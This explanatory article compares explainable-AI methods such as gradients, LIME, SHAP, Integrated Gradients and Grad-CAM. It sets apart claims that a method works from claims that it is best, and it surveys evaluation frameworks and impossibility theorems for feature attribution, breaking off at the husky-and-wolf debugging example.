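# Whether an explanation method can do a task, and whether it is the best method for it

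## What is the difference between a method that works and a method that is best?

An explanation method produces information about why a trained machine-learning model gives its outputs. A model that sorts X-rays into healthy and diseased may have millions of numerical settings, and nobody can tell from reading them why it sorted an X-ray as it did. An explanation method produces something a person can inspect, such as a heatmap over the X-ray or a short list of symptoms with a weight beside each. The research field is called explainable AI, or XAI.

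An experiment that shows whether an explanation method can do a task may not show whether it does the task better than the alternatives, and the reverse is also true. Developers use these methods to look for faults in their models, and papers often report that a method exposed one. Some readers then conclude that the method is the best tool for the job, while others see it score worse than another method in a benchmark and conclude that it does not work, but neither conclusion follows from the result.

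### Five common methods

Many of the best-known methods are feature attributions, which score each input feature, such as a pixel or a table column, for its influence on one output. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) distinguishes model-specific methods, which use the model's internals and so depend on its type, from model-agnostic methods, which use only inputs and outputs. It also distinguishes local explanations, which cover a single case, from global explanations, which cover a model's behaviour across a population. Gradients, LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM all give local explanations.

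The gradient is the oldest and simplest of the five. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) start from a linear model, where the weight on a pixel shows how much that pixel counts towards a class such as "dog". A deep network is not linear, but near any one image it behaves approximately like a linear function whose weights are the derivatives of the class score with respect to each pixel. A large derivative means that a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot. One backward pass through the network computes all the derivatives, which together form an image called a saliency map. These maps tend to be noisy, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

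LIME explains a model's prediction without access to the model's internals. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, split the input into parts a person can recognise: words in a text, or patches of similar pixels in an image. They delete random selections of these parts and record the model's output for each altered copy. Then they fit a small linear model to these outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients show which words or patches pushed the prediction up or down, and serve as the explanation.

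SHAP comes from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value is a rule for dividing a payout among players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the features as players and the prediction as the payout. A feature's score is the change in the model's expected prediction when that feature is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the features one at a time. Twenty features make about a million combinations, so software estimates the values. Lundberg and Lee also proved that only one set of additive scores has all three of these properties: the scores sum to the model's output, an absent feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

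Integrated Gradients repairs a defect in the plain gradient. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a toy network with a single input, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Its output climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore zero, and the only input there is gets no credit. Their remedy is to pick a neutral reference input x′, for example a black image, and to collect the gradients along the straight line from there to the real input:

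score of feature i = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the toy network, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying that by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

Class activation maps apply to convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. Grad-CAM is the most widely applicable version. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) use the last convolutional layer, whose channels respond to patterns such as object parts and preserve their locations in the image. They compute the gradient of the class score with respect to each channel, average it over the image to get one weight per channel, add up the weighted channels and set negative values in the sum to zero. The result is a coarse heatmap, 14 by 14 cells in the networks they used, which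 software then stretches over the photograph.

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley calculation can disagree even on a trivial function. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with the reference at (0, 0) and the real input at (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the reference to the real input. The Shapley calculation switches the inputs from their reference values to their real values one at a time. It gives each input half the credit, because the output changes only when the second switch is made, and each input is switched second in half of the orders. Both methods have a uniqueness proof; Integrated Gradients, for example, is the only method of its family that treats interchangeable inputs alike. The proofs establish which properties each method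 has, but not which method would help an engineer find a bug, and Sundararajan and colleagues themselves call a preference between the two answers "somewhat subjective".

### Debugging and validation

An IEEE glossary of software terms, reproduced by the climate-modelling project ESMF, defines debugging as detecting, locating and correcting faults. Explanation methods can help detect and locate faults, but correcting them, for instance by cleaning the data and retraining, is a separate job. For a machine-learning model, debugging therefore means detecting and locating faults in the model, its training data or its inputs.

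Ribeiro and colleagues cite a case in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis in both the training and validation data. A model that used the ID would look accurate on both, and its reliance on the ID would be very hard to notice from the predictions alone. An explanation that lists "patient ID" among the reasons for a prediction reveals the problem. This is an example of a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the real task.

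Validation is the broader check of whether a model is fit for its intended use. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, adopts an international definition under which validation confirms that a product meets the requirements "for a specific intended use or application". How hard the check is depends on the data. *Model Science* (Biecek and Samek, 2025) describes four levels of testing, from easiest to hardest: the training data itself, held-out data of the same kind, data from another period or region, and inputs designed to break the model. The patient-ID model would pass the first two levels but probably fail the third, at a hospital that numbers its patients differently.

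NIST adds that explainable systems are easier to debug and monitor. That may well be true of many systems, but the claim can't be tested as written because it doesn't specify a method, a kind of model or a user.

### Two claims and twenty models

Testing whether a method works or is best requires a score. Let S(m, c) be how well people do a task with method m in setting c, where a higher number is better. The setting consists of the application, the type of data, the class of model and the intended users.

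A **capability claim** is the claim that S(m, c) exceeds the score of a null baseline by a margin that matters. A null baseline is a control with no real explanatory content, such as a random explanation, an irrelevant one, or none at all. A **superiority claim** is the claim that S(m, c) is at least S(m′, c) for every method m′ in a named comparison set.

In an invented example, a hospital group owns 20 image classifiers, ten of them faulty, and its engineers must identify which are faulty. Without explanations, they do no better than chance and get 10 right. The group decides that getting three more right would justify the cost of a new tool. Engineers get 14 right with explanation method A and 17 with explanation method B. Another team uses a direct baseline, which does the same task without any explanation. The team feeds each classifier altered images, watches how the outputs change,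 and gets 19 right.

Method A works, since the engineers managed four more models with it than they did unaided, but it is not the best method in any comparison here. Method B also works, and it is the better of the two explanation methods. "B is best" is true when only A and B are compared, but it becomes false when the direct test is included, even though B itself has not changed. A paper on method B could honestly report that B beat A and still lead the hospital to choose the wrong tool.

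Suppose three other methods are tested on the same 20 models, and C gets 10 right, D gets 9 and E gets 8. Method C meets the definition of superiority, but the hospital could expect to do just as well by flipping a coin. A ranking that lists only first, second and third place would not show this.

So a method can meet either standard, working or being best, without meeting the other. Under two conditions, though, being best says more about whether a method works. If the comparison set includes the null baseline, the winner cannot do worse than the null, though it may only tie with it, as C does. And if any method in the set has already passed the capability test in that setting, every method that scores at least as high passes too. Both conditions require the scores, which is a good reason to distrust any ranking that omits them.

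The choice of null baseline matters as much as the choice of rival methods. If the unaided engineers had got 13 right, perhaps by studying the error rates, method A would have added only one more correct model and failed the hospital's own test. Sample size also matters. In one batch of 20, coin flips would get 14 or more right about 6% of the time and 17 or more about once in 800 tries. A single trial would therefore give decent evidence that B works, shaky evidence that A works, and very poor evidence that B beats A. Showing that one method beats another usually takes more data than showing that a method works, because the scores of two working methods tend to be closer to each other than to chance.

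Published results can depend on details just as small. Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether heatmaps could locate objects in photographs, and compared Grad-CAM with the older class activation mapping (CAM). Grad-CAM had the lower localisation error when only the network's first guess counted (56.51% against 57.20%), but CAM had the lower error when the top five guesses counted (45.14% against 46.41%). Both methods can clearly locate many objects, and which is better depends on the scoring rule. These error rates don't measure whether an engineer could use the heatmaps to pick out a faulty model.

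### Why each part of the setting changes the score

Whether an explanation method is useful can depend on the kind of fault people are looking for, even when the data, the type of network and the engineer are the same. LIME's best-known success concerns a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. LIME can show this because it builds explanations from patches of the image, and snow fills particular patches. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that the same technique cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned pictures as "retro", because the presence or absence of a patch does not capture an overall tint.

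**Data type.** Integrated Gradients needs a reference input, usually a black image for photographs. The formula multiplies by the difference between a pixel and its reference, so a black pixel scores zero however the network uses it. If a network had learned to rely on a black pen mark on a scan, the mark would get no credit. A table of blood values has no equivalent of black, so the analyst has to choose another reference, and values that match that reference will score zero instead.

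CAM works only on networks with a particular final structure. Selvaraju and colleagues report that applying it to a standard network requires altering the architecture and retraining, which in their comparison raised classification error from 30.38% to 33.40%. The explanation is then of a different, slightly less accurate model. Grad-CAM avoids the rebuilding but still requires a convolutional network, so it cannot explain a random forest, a model made of many decision trees. LIME can explain both kinds of model, but in 2016 it took under three seconds to explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees and about ten minutes for one from a large image network.

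Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, describes a survey in which 148 people chose the best explanations of animal photographs without knowing which method had made them. ProtoPNet received 1,045 points, ahead of ACE with 763 and RISE with 643. Respondents who had used XAI methods before favoured ProtoPNet more strongly, while those without such experience preferred ACE. Respondents chose the explanations they liked and didn't have to find a fault, so the survey is weak evidence about debugging. It does show that the method with the most points overall may not be the one a particular group prefers.

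Users also differ in how much access they have to a model. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) points out that developers may prefer model-specific methods, while operators and affected people often face somebody else's closed system and depend on model-agnostic ones. An outside auditor who can't access the network's internals can't use Grad-CAM, however well it works for the developer. Users also need answers to different questions. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) contrasts a farmer deciding when to plant, who may need an explanation of one forecast, with a government body setting water policy, which may need a view of the whole model.

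When researchers leave these parts open, disputes over a method tend to go unresolved. In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) follows three lines of research, on images, text and graphs, and finds a similar pattern in each. A method does well in a simple set-up, later tests cast doubt on it, and further tests give conflicting results, leaving it unclear which variant suits which practical task. The dispute over text concerned attention weights, the numbers that set how much a language model draws on each word. One group concluded that these weights do not explain the model's behaviour. A second group found the first group's tests insufficient. A third objected that all the earlier work had used a single type of language task and that the weights explain more on other types, so part of the dispute arose because no one had specified the type of task.

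### The silver bullet and the two cultures

Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, call the search for one best method the "silver bullet" fallacy and trace it to the way researchers write. A typical paper lists properties that a good explanation should have, then presents a method that has them. The SHAP paper lists three properties and the LIME paper lists different ones, and a reader of either may conclude that its method is the right one. But the methods measure slightly different things, such as sensitivity or relevance, and rest on different assumptions about the model and the data.

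Biecek and Samek accept that one method can suit a specific context better than another. They object only to calling a method "best" without stating the setting. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by considering users. It argues that a universally preferable explanation is unlikely because different methods expose different information about a model and people have different needs. Determining whether any method could, even in principle, be best for every purpose requires theorems.

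Biecek and Samek list four more fallacies, including the beliefs that models divide neatly into interpretable ones and black boxes, that user studies are the ultimate test of every method, and that explanations exist to raise users' trust. The first is a fallacy because even a linear model is hard for anyone to follow if it has enough variables.

The remaining one, which matters most for debugging, is the belief in a "true explanation" that a method should reproduce, such as a doctor's outline of a tumour. Suppose a heatmap highlights the corner of an X-ray instead of the tumour. The explanation will score badly on a benchmark that measures overlap with the doctor's outline. But the model may really be using the corner, perhaps because a label is printed there, in which case the heatmap has exposed a faulty model.

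Biecek and Samek attribute these confusions to two cultures with different audiences. BLUE XAI serves people affected by a decision, such as bank customers or patients. It emphasises simple, understandable explanations and is concerned with responsible models, legal issues, trust and ethics. RED XAI serves the developers and auditors who research, explore and debug models. They have technical training, so their explanations can be complicated as long as they are faithful (they accurately reflect what the model computes) and can be acted on. The colours also allude to computer security, where a red team attacks a system to find its weak points and a blue team defends it.

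The division between the two cultures directly affects S(m, c). A short, reassuring explanation might score well with loan applicants but be useless to an engineer who suspects a fault, and the reverse might be true of a dense diagnostic plot. Biecek and Samek admit that the division is a simplification, and they count SHAP among the methods that serve both cultures.

Biecek and Samek's position paper presents arguments but no measurements. Its argument that no single method is best for every task is persuasive. Their view that benchmarks should encourage a wider range of techniques, rather than identify the single most effective method, is easier to dispute. A developer with one afternoon to investigate a suspicious model still has to choose which method to try first, and a ranking for that task would help, whatever the merits of using several methods together. Their doubts about user studies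 also hold only up to a point. They are right that inexperienced students are poor substitutes for expert radiologists, but by the same reasoning, a tool for developers needs to be tested with developers. Their own criterion, that a method is good if it provides a measurable benefit, also supports such testing.

### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) discusses how close a test has to come to real use and distinguishes three levels.

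- *Application-grounded* evaluation puts real users on the real task, for example doctors making diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the method with explanations that people have written, a much stiffer test than a comparison with nothing.
- *Human-grounded* evaluation keeps people but simplifies the task, often with lay participants. They may choose the better of two explanations, or predict the model's output from an explanation and an input.
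- *Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people. A formal proxy measure takes their place, such as how few features an explanation uses.

In a top-level evaluation, the hospital's own engineers would sort its 20 classifiers. A human-grounded test could have students sort toy models with planted faults, and a functionally-grounded test could use a program to compute a faithfulness score for each heatmap. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model or measure in question, and possibly also when a method is immature or when human experiments would be unethical. They also say that the claim should match the evaluation. A high faithfulness score supports a claim about faithfulness, but the claim that engineers will find more faults needs separate evidence.

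Doshi-Velez and Kim also imagined a large matrix with a row for each real-world task, a column for each method, and the method's performance on the task in each cell. A cell is close to S(m, c), provided that its row specifies the whole setting. A capability claim requires one cell and the null baseline in the same row. A superiority claim requires the cells in that row for every method in the comparison set, and a claim that a method is best at everything would require its column to lead in every row. Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped that patterns in a filled matrix would show which tasks share features such as time pressure or the user's expertise, and so predict which methods to try on a new problem. They also warned that the matrix would be expensive to fill, since each cell requires an evaluation in a real application.

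Most of the matrix is still empty. Suh, Smith and colleagues (*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, 2025) searched the literature with a professional librarian and found 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability or interpretability. Only 128 (0.7%) included any kind of study with people. The search surely caught papers that never claimed to help anyone understand a model, so the percentage overstates the neglect, but 128 is still a small number for a field of this size.

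Comparisons between explanation methods are rarer still. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) covers studies that involved users. Of these, 55 used a single explanation method, and only four explicitly compared several. A single-method study can support the claim that its method works if it has a proper control, but it cannot rank that method against other explanation methods.

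## Can any explanation method be best for every purpose?

No feature attribution can be best for every purpose, because different questions about the same network and input can require different scores. The toy network that Sundararajan and colleagues used to motivate Integrated Gradients shows this. At x = 2, where the output has levelled off, Integrated Gradients gives a score of 1 and the gradient is 0. An engineer who wants to know how much higher the output is than it would be at x = 0 needs the score of 1, while an engineer who wants to know whether a small change to x would alter the output needs the gradient of 0.

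A toy example can't show whether the conflict also arises in realistic networks, or how badly a method can fail at the wrong task. Researchers have proved several theorems on these points since 2022, under quite different assumptions.

### Eight methods as simple approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight well-known methods are versions of one procedure. Each method replaces the complicated model f with a simple model g that behaves like f around the input x₀. In all eight cases g is linear, and its weights are the explanation. The procedure is:

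g* = the g in G that minimises the average of ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) over random alterations ξ drawn from Z

G is the class of simple models. Z is the neighbourhood, a procedure for making altered copies of x₀. The loss ℓ measures how badly g matches f on one altered copy. Its average over the neighbourhood must be zero only when g and f agree on every copy.

The methods differ only in their neighbourhood and their loss. Some require g to match the outputs of f, and others require it to match the gradients.

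| Method | How to alter the input | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Add random noise, and let its size shrink to zero | Gradients |
| SmoothGrad | Add random noise of a fixed size | Gradients |
| C-LIME | Add random noise of a fixed size | Outputs |
| Integrated Gradients | Multiply the whole input by a random number between 0 and 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient × Input | Multiply the whole input by a random number very close to 1 | Gradients |
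| LIME | Set random features to zero, with more weight on copies close to the original | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Set random features to zero, with weights from the Shapley formula | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Set one feature at a time to zero | Change in output |

SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input, illustrates the equivalence. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, its weight vector w. Matching gradients therefore means finding the w with the smallest average squared distance to the gradients of f at the noisy copies. The mean of a set of vectors minimises the average squared distance to them, so w is the average gradient, which is what SmoothGrad returns.

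Han and colleagues also checked the equivalence numerically by explaining 100 predictions with seven of the methods, once using a standard software library and once using the matching approximation. The two sets of explanations were very similar. Grad-CAM does not fit the scheme, so the scheme's conclusions do not automatically apply to Grad-CAM's heatmaps.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

If every method approximates the model over its own neighbourhood, an explanation may be accurate in one neighbourhood and poor in another. Han and colleagues prove that if the model is sufficiently complicated, every explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood is poor in some other. Let d(f, G) be the smallest worst-case error, over all possible inputs, with which any simple model in the class G can approximate the model f. If an explanation g* from G has error at most ε throughout some neighbourhood,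 then however small ε is, there is another neighbourhood in which the largest error of g* is at least d(f, G).

The proof uses the input, among all possible inputs, where g* has its largest error. The points on the straight line from x₀ to that input form a new neighbourhood. Because this neighbourhood includes the worst input, the largest error of g* there equals its largest error anywhere. By definition, no simple model has a worst-case error below d(f, G), so the largest error of g* in the new neighbourhood is at least d(f, G).

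For example, let f(x) = x² for inputs between −2 and 2, let the explanation at x = 1 be a straight line, and let the error be the vertical distance between the two. The tangent at 1 is the line 2x − 1, and its error is (x − 1)². This error never exceeds 0.01 between 0.9 and 1.1, but at x = −2 the curve is at 4 and the tangent is at −5, an error of 9. The straight line with the smallest maximum error over the whole range is the flat line at height 2. It is never off by more than 2, but it is off by 1 at x = 1, where the tangent is exact. An engineer interested in small changes around x = 1 should use the tangent, and one who wants a rough guide to the whole range should use the flat line.

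The theorem has less practical force than its name suggests. It concerns the largest error, not the average, and the input that produces that error may be one no user would ever supply. It also concerns a fixed explanation, but an engineer who needed accuracy over a wider range could widen LIME's neighbourhood and get a new explanation. Han and colleagues conclude that looking for the best explanation is futile until someone specifies the neighbourhood, and that the best explanation is then the g* for that neighbourhood.

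The theorem also rules nothing out when f is itself one of the simple models, because d(f, G) is then zero. But the eight methods do not all agree even on a linear model. If a feature has weight 3 and value 2, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return 3, while the other five return 6, the weight times the value. Han and colleagues treat 3 as correct for continuous data, because they think a method should recover the model whenever the model is simple enough to recover. They therefore recommend the three noise-adding methods for continuous data, or Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input with a corrected loss. For features that are either on or off, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP and Occlusion.

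Their stronger reason for avoiding on-off methods on continuous data is that these methods can miss a feature entirely. For example, sin(πx) equals 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so switching the feature off at x = 1 changes nothing and its score is zero, even though the function is falling steeply there. The preference for 3 over 6 is less compelling, because 6 is how much the feature adds to this particular output, and a bank that has to explain one applicant's credit score may well want that number.

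An experiment with a real dataset showed the same pattern as the theorem. Han and colleagues trained a network to predict life expectancy from 20 features of a country's population, economy and health. They then altered the features that each explanation ranked as least important, which should hardly change the prediction if the ranking is good. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best. When they instead added random noise to the features, using the same network and explanations, SmoothGrad and the gradient did best. The results were consistent across the other models and datasets they tested.

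### A user's question as a statistical test

An engineer usually wants a good approximation only as a means to answer a question about the model. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, therefore treat the engineer's question as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that raising an applicant's income a little would not raise the model's score, and the alternative that it would. The engineer sees the attribution and can use any rule to choose between them, including the obvious one of choosing the alternative when the attribution is positive.

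A rule's sensitivity is the probability that it answers yes when yes is correct, and its specificity is the probability that it answers no when no is correct. For medical diagnostic tests, these are averages over patients, but here they are worst cases over models. Sensitivity is the rule's lowest success rate on any model for which yes is correct, and specificity is its lowest success rate on any model for which no is correct.

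Random guessing is the baseline. Someone who ignores the attribution and answers yes with probability q has a sensitivity of q and a specificity of 1 − q, which always add up to 1. For a perfect rule, the sum would be 2. In the worst case, an attribution helps with the question only if some rule based on it has a sum above 1.

The theorem applies to methods with two properties:

- **Completeness.** The scores of all the features add up to f(x) minus the average output over a set of baseline inputs.
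- **Linearity.** If one model is the sum of two others, its attribution is the sum of their attributions.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The gradient is linear but, as the toy network shows, not complete.

### Why complete and linear methods can fail

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any complete and linear method, and any rule for reading its scores, sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1. The result holds if the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition neural networks easily meet. A method can be both complete and linear and still fail totally at some tasks, even though these properties sound desirable and researchers often advertise them when they propose new methods.

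The core of the proof involves only one feature. By completeness, its score is the output at x minus the average output over the baseline. The engineer's question is about a small interval around x, and some of the baseline inputs lie outside that interval. Now take two models, one whose output rises near x and one whose output falls. Changing a model outside the interval doesn't affect the correct answer, but it can change the baseline average and therefore the score. Raising the output at those baseline inputs lowers the score, and vice versa, so the two models can be adjusted to have exactly the same score.

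An engineer who sees the same score for the rising and falling models will answer yes with the same probability, q, for both. The rising model then limits sensitivity to at most q, and the falling model limits specificity to at most 1 − q. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features. When a model is a sum of parts that each use one feature, SHAP and Integrated Gradients score each feature from its own part alone, so the same adjustment works on one feature at a time.

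The plain gradient avoids this problem for very local questions. Suppose the engineer asks whether a vanishingly small increase in a feature would raise or lower the output. The gradient is the rate of that change, so its sign gives the right answer wherever it isn't zero. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient succeeds at this kind of task, while complete and linear methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients can't beat guessing in the worst case. The gradient's advantage may disappear for larger changes, since a function can rise at x and start falling shortly afterwards.

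### A worked example with a quadratic

The failure can occur even with an ordinary model, such as f(x) = x² − x. At x = 1, the output is 0. At two baseline points, 0.8 and −0.8, the outputs are −0.16 and 1.44, which average 0.64, so the attribution is 0 − 0.64 = −0.64. With a single feature, SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give this number if they average over the same two points.

The slope at x = 1 is +1, and raising x to 1.1 raises the output from 0 to 0.11. The negative score suggests instead that the feature is pulling the output down and that raising it would lower the output further. The score correctly describes how the output differs from the baseline average, and is misleading only when the engineer uses it to predict the effect of a change.

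A cleverer rule would not help either. The straight line f(x) = −0.64x has the same score at x = 1, since its output there is −0.64 and its baseline average is 0, but the line falls where the quadratic rises. An engineer who knows only the score cannot tell which model produced it.

If the engineer knows that the model is linear, the ambiguity goes away. For f(x) = wx + b, the score is w(x − μ), where μ is the baseline mean. When x is above the mean, the score has the same sign as w, so a positive score means that raising the feature raises the output. When x is below the mean, the score has the opposite sign, so the engineer also needs to know the mean. The engineer can then calculate w exactly from the score, except when x equals the mean, where the score is always zero.

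The gap between score and slope can be much larger than in the quadratic, depending on the baseline. The function xⁿ − x has a slope of n − 1 at x = 1. If the baseline points average zero, the score there is minus the baseline average of xⁿ. If that average is also between ½ and 1, the score stays between −1 and −½ however steep the function becomes. The points 0.8 and −0.8 meet both conditions for n = 2, where xⁿ averages 0.64, but not for n = 4, where it averages 0.41. For x⁴ − x, the slope is 3, and the score with baseline points 0.95 and −0.95 is about −0.81.

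### Tests on ordinary networks

A worst-case theorem guarantees only that troublesome models exist. To see whether ordinary training produces them, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and examined explanations for 20 examples. They tested two tasks, recourse and identifying spurious features. Recourse means working out how a feature would have to change to get a different result, as a rejected loan applicant might want to do.

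SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance. Methods that are more local could do better on tabular data, as the theory implies, but every method was close to chance on images. The gradient's guarantee covers only vanishingly small changes, and these results suggest that it doesn't extend far enough to be useful for images.

These results count against a capability claim as well as a superiority claim, because a method must beat chance to support either. However, the tests measured only whether a score predicts how a network responds to a change in a feature. No engineer looked at the explanations, so the results don't cover uses such as noticing that many heatmaps highlight snow.

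### Querying the model directly

In the quadratic example, a user can easily solve the task by running the model at x = 1 and x = 1.1 and comparing the outputs. This direct baseline uses no explanation method. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that once a user has stated the task precisely, repeated model evaluations can outperform many more complex attribution methods.

Their analysis also shows that the procedure takes about 20,000 evaluations for a model with ten features. This number grows exponentially with the number of features because the procedure has to cover combinations of changes. Trying just three values of each feature means 59,049 combinations for ten features and about 3.5 billion for twenty. The procedure is infeasible for an image with thousands of pixels unless the engineer first groups the pixels into a few patches.

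For ten features, though, saving computation is a weak reason to choose SHAP. An exact SHAP calculation runs the model on 1,024 combinations of features, once per baseline input. With 20 baseline inputs, that makes 20,480 runs, about as many as the direct test. Narrow questions need fewer runs. An engineer who wants to know how the output responds to one feature, with the others held fixed, could run the model at 21 values of that feature and plot the result. The plot might miss a sudden spike between two of the values, so even this test assumes that the output doesn't change too abruptly.

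A more serious limitation of direct queries is that the engineer has to know what to ask. For the model that relied on patient ID numbers, changing the ID and rerunning the model would expose the fault at once, but only if somebody thought to try it. An engineer can try every column in a table of 30, but with photographs the possible faults are too varied to list, and an explanation might point to one nobody had suspected. The impossibility theorems don't cover this use of explanations, because they apply to a question the user has already chosen.

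### Explanations and changes in the data

An explanation may suit the data a developer has and fail when the data change. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proves a theorem about this. Li treats an explanation as a small predictive model and compares its error with that of the true relationship between inputs and outcomes. On the original data, the two average errors differ by at most a small amount, ε₀. But in some region A of the data, the explanation is systematically wrong, and its average error exceeds that of the true relationship by at least δ.

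Suppose the data shift so that a share λ of cases comes from region A and the rest from the original mix. The cases from A add at least λδ to the explanation's extra error. On the original mix, the explanation might have been slightly better than the truth by luck, but by no more than ε₀, so its extra error on the shifted data is at least λδ − ε₀.

Suppose errors range from 0 to 1, ε₀ is 0.01 and δ is 0.5. If the explanation is never better than the truth outside region A, the region contains at most 2% of the original cases, and an ordinary test might easily miss it. If a further tenth of the cases then comes from A, perhaps because a hospital starts admitting patients from a new district, the explanation's extra error is at least 0.04.

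Li says such a shift leaves the true model unaffected, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. Under the bound, the true relationship's own error can change by up to λ times the maximum loss. In this example that is 0.1, which is larger than the guaranteed 0.04. The theorem also assumes that a region like A exists. Any explanation simpler than the model must differ from it somewhere, but the differences might be scattered or fall on inputs that never occur.

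Li proposes generating many explanations and combining them. The combination may well be more reliable than any single explanation in it, but it is still a simplification. If it is also systematically wrong in some region, the same theorem applies to it.

The theorem's definition of faithfulness is also wrong for debugging. Li calls an explanation faithful when it reflects the true relationship in the data, but an engineer looking for faults needs to know what the model computes.

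The same distinction matters when explanations differ between models. Li trained several kinds of model on 10,000 simulated credit scores. All the models had low error, but their SHAP values sometimes ranked the features differently. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, a full ranking can't be both faithful to each model and stable across retraining. That is a problem for anyone who wants to learn about credit risk from a single model. An engineer checking one model has less reason to worry, since two models that use the features differently should have different explanations.

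### What the worst cases leave open

Worst-case theorems cover every model in a class, including many that no training procedure would produce, so the results may improve if the class is smaller. Günther, Szabados and colleagues study how much smaller it has to be in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025). Someone who knows a model's prediction at x₀ can rule out the functions that would give a different prediction. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it makes the remaining set of functions less complex, which they measure by how well its functions can fit random labels.

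By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if all one knows is that the model is differentiable. It rules out every function with a different slope at x₀, but a tiny adjustment only around x₀ can give any of those functions the right slope. The remaining functions can therefore fit random labels as well as the full set could. This is compatible with the gradient's success in the work of Bilodeau and colleagues, because the gradient gives the slope at x₀ correctly but, without further assumptions, implies nothing about the model's behaviour elsewhere.

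SHAP draws on a much larger part of the data, but Günther and colleagues prove that it is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. The SHAP scores at x₀ depend on the overall average output and on the outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with x₀. A deep enough tree can fit any other set of points while keeping those quantities fixed.

Günther and colleagues show that modest restrictions on the model can make explanations informative. Gradients become informative if the model's slopes are bounded and can't change too quickly, and SHAP becomes informative if the trees have limited depth. A developer can also supply more than a single explanation, such as a guarantee that the gradient stays nearly constant throughout a region around x₀. Günther and colleagues consider current local explanations meaningless without some assurance of this kind. That is too strong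 for debugging, where the direction of the model's response at one input may be what the engineer needs. Their definition also counts an explanation as informative if it reduces complexity even slightly, so an informative explanation may not be useful.

The choice of baseline matters as well, so a claim about "SHAP" that omits the baseline doesn't identify a single method. In the quadratic example, using 0.8 as the only reference gives a score of +0.16, which has the right sign. The proof by Bilodeau and colleagues relies on baseline inputs outside the interval of interest. Keeping the baseline inside the interval avoids that construction, but the scores then describe only local behaviour. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists five such choices that together determine an attribution: the reference, the value function (which defines what it means for a feature to be present), the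 path, the distribution of alterations, and the rule for what the scores must add up to. It proposes that every study report all five.

The theorems allow a best method once the setting is fixed. When engineers test a finite list of methods on the same task, at least one method gets the highest score. Each row of the matrix that Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined therefore has at least one leading method, although the theorems rule out a method that leads in every row.

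For some measures, we can work out mathematically which explanation will score best before testing any. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) measures how well an explanation's scores predict the change in output when someone alters the input. The best explanation depends on the alterations. If they are vanishingly small, it is the gradient. Other alterations lead to Occlusion or Shapley values, once each score is multiplied by the feature's value. A developer who knows which alterations matter would therefore know which explanation is best by this measure.

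*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) takes the idea further by noting that, for each metric, a search can find the explanation with the best possible score. The paper applies a search to two common metrics, which measure how much a prediction changes when someone deletes the features that an explanation marks as important, or keeps only those features. The resulting explanations scored at least as well as those from LIME and other existing methods. The search is therefore a strong choice for anyone who cares about these two metrics, but a developer who wants to find faulty models still needs evidence from models with known faults.

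## Which model bugs have explanation methods been shown to find?

Among model bugs, explanation methods have been most successful at finding visible spurious correlations that the tester already suspects. They have been less successful at finding spurious correlations that nobody suspects, and few experiments have compared explanation methods with testing the model directly.

### Huskies, wolves and a clever horse

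Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad husky-and-wolf classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf, but no husky, stood in snow. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

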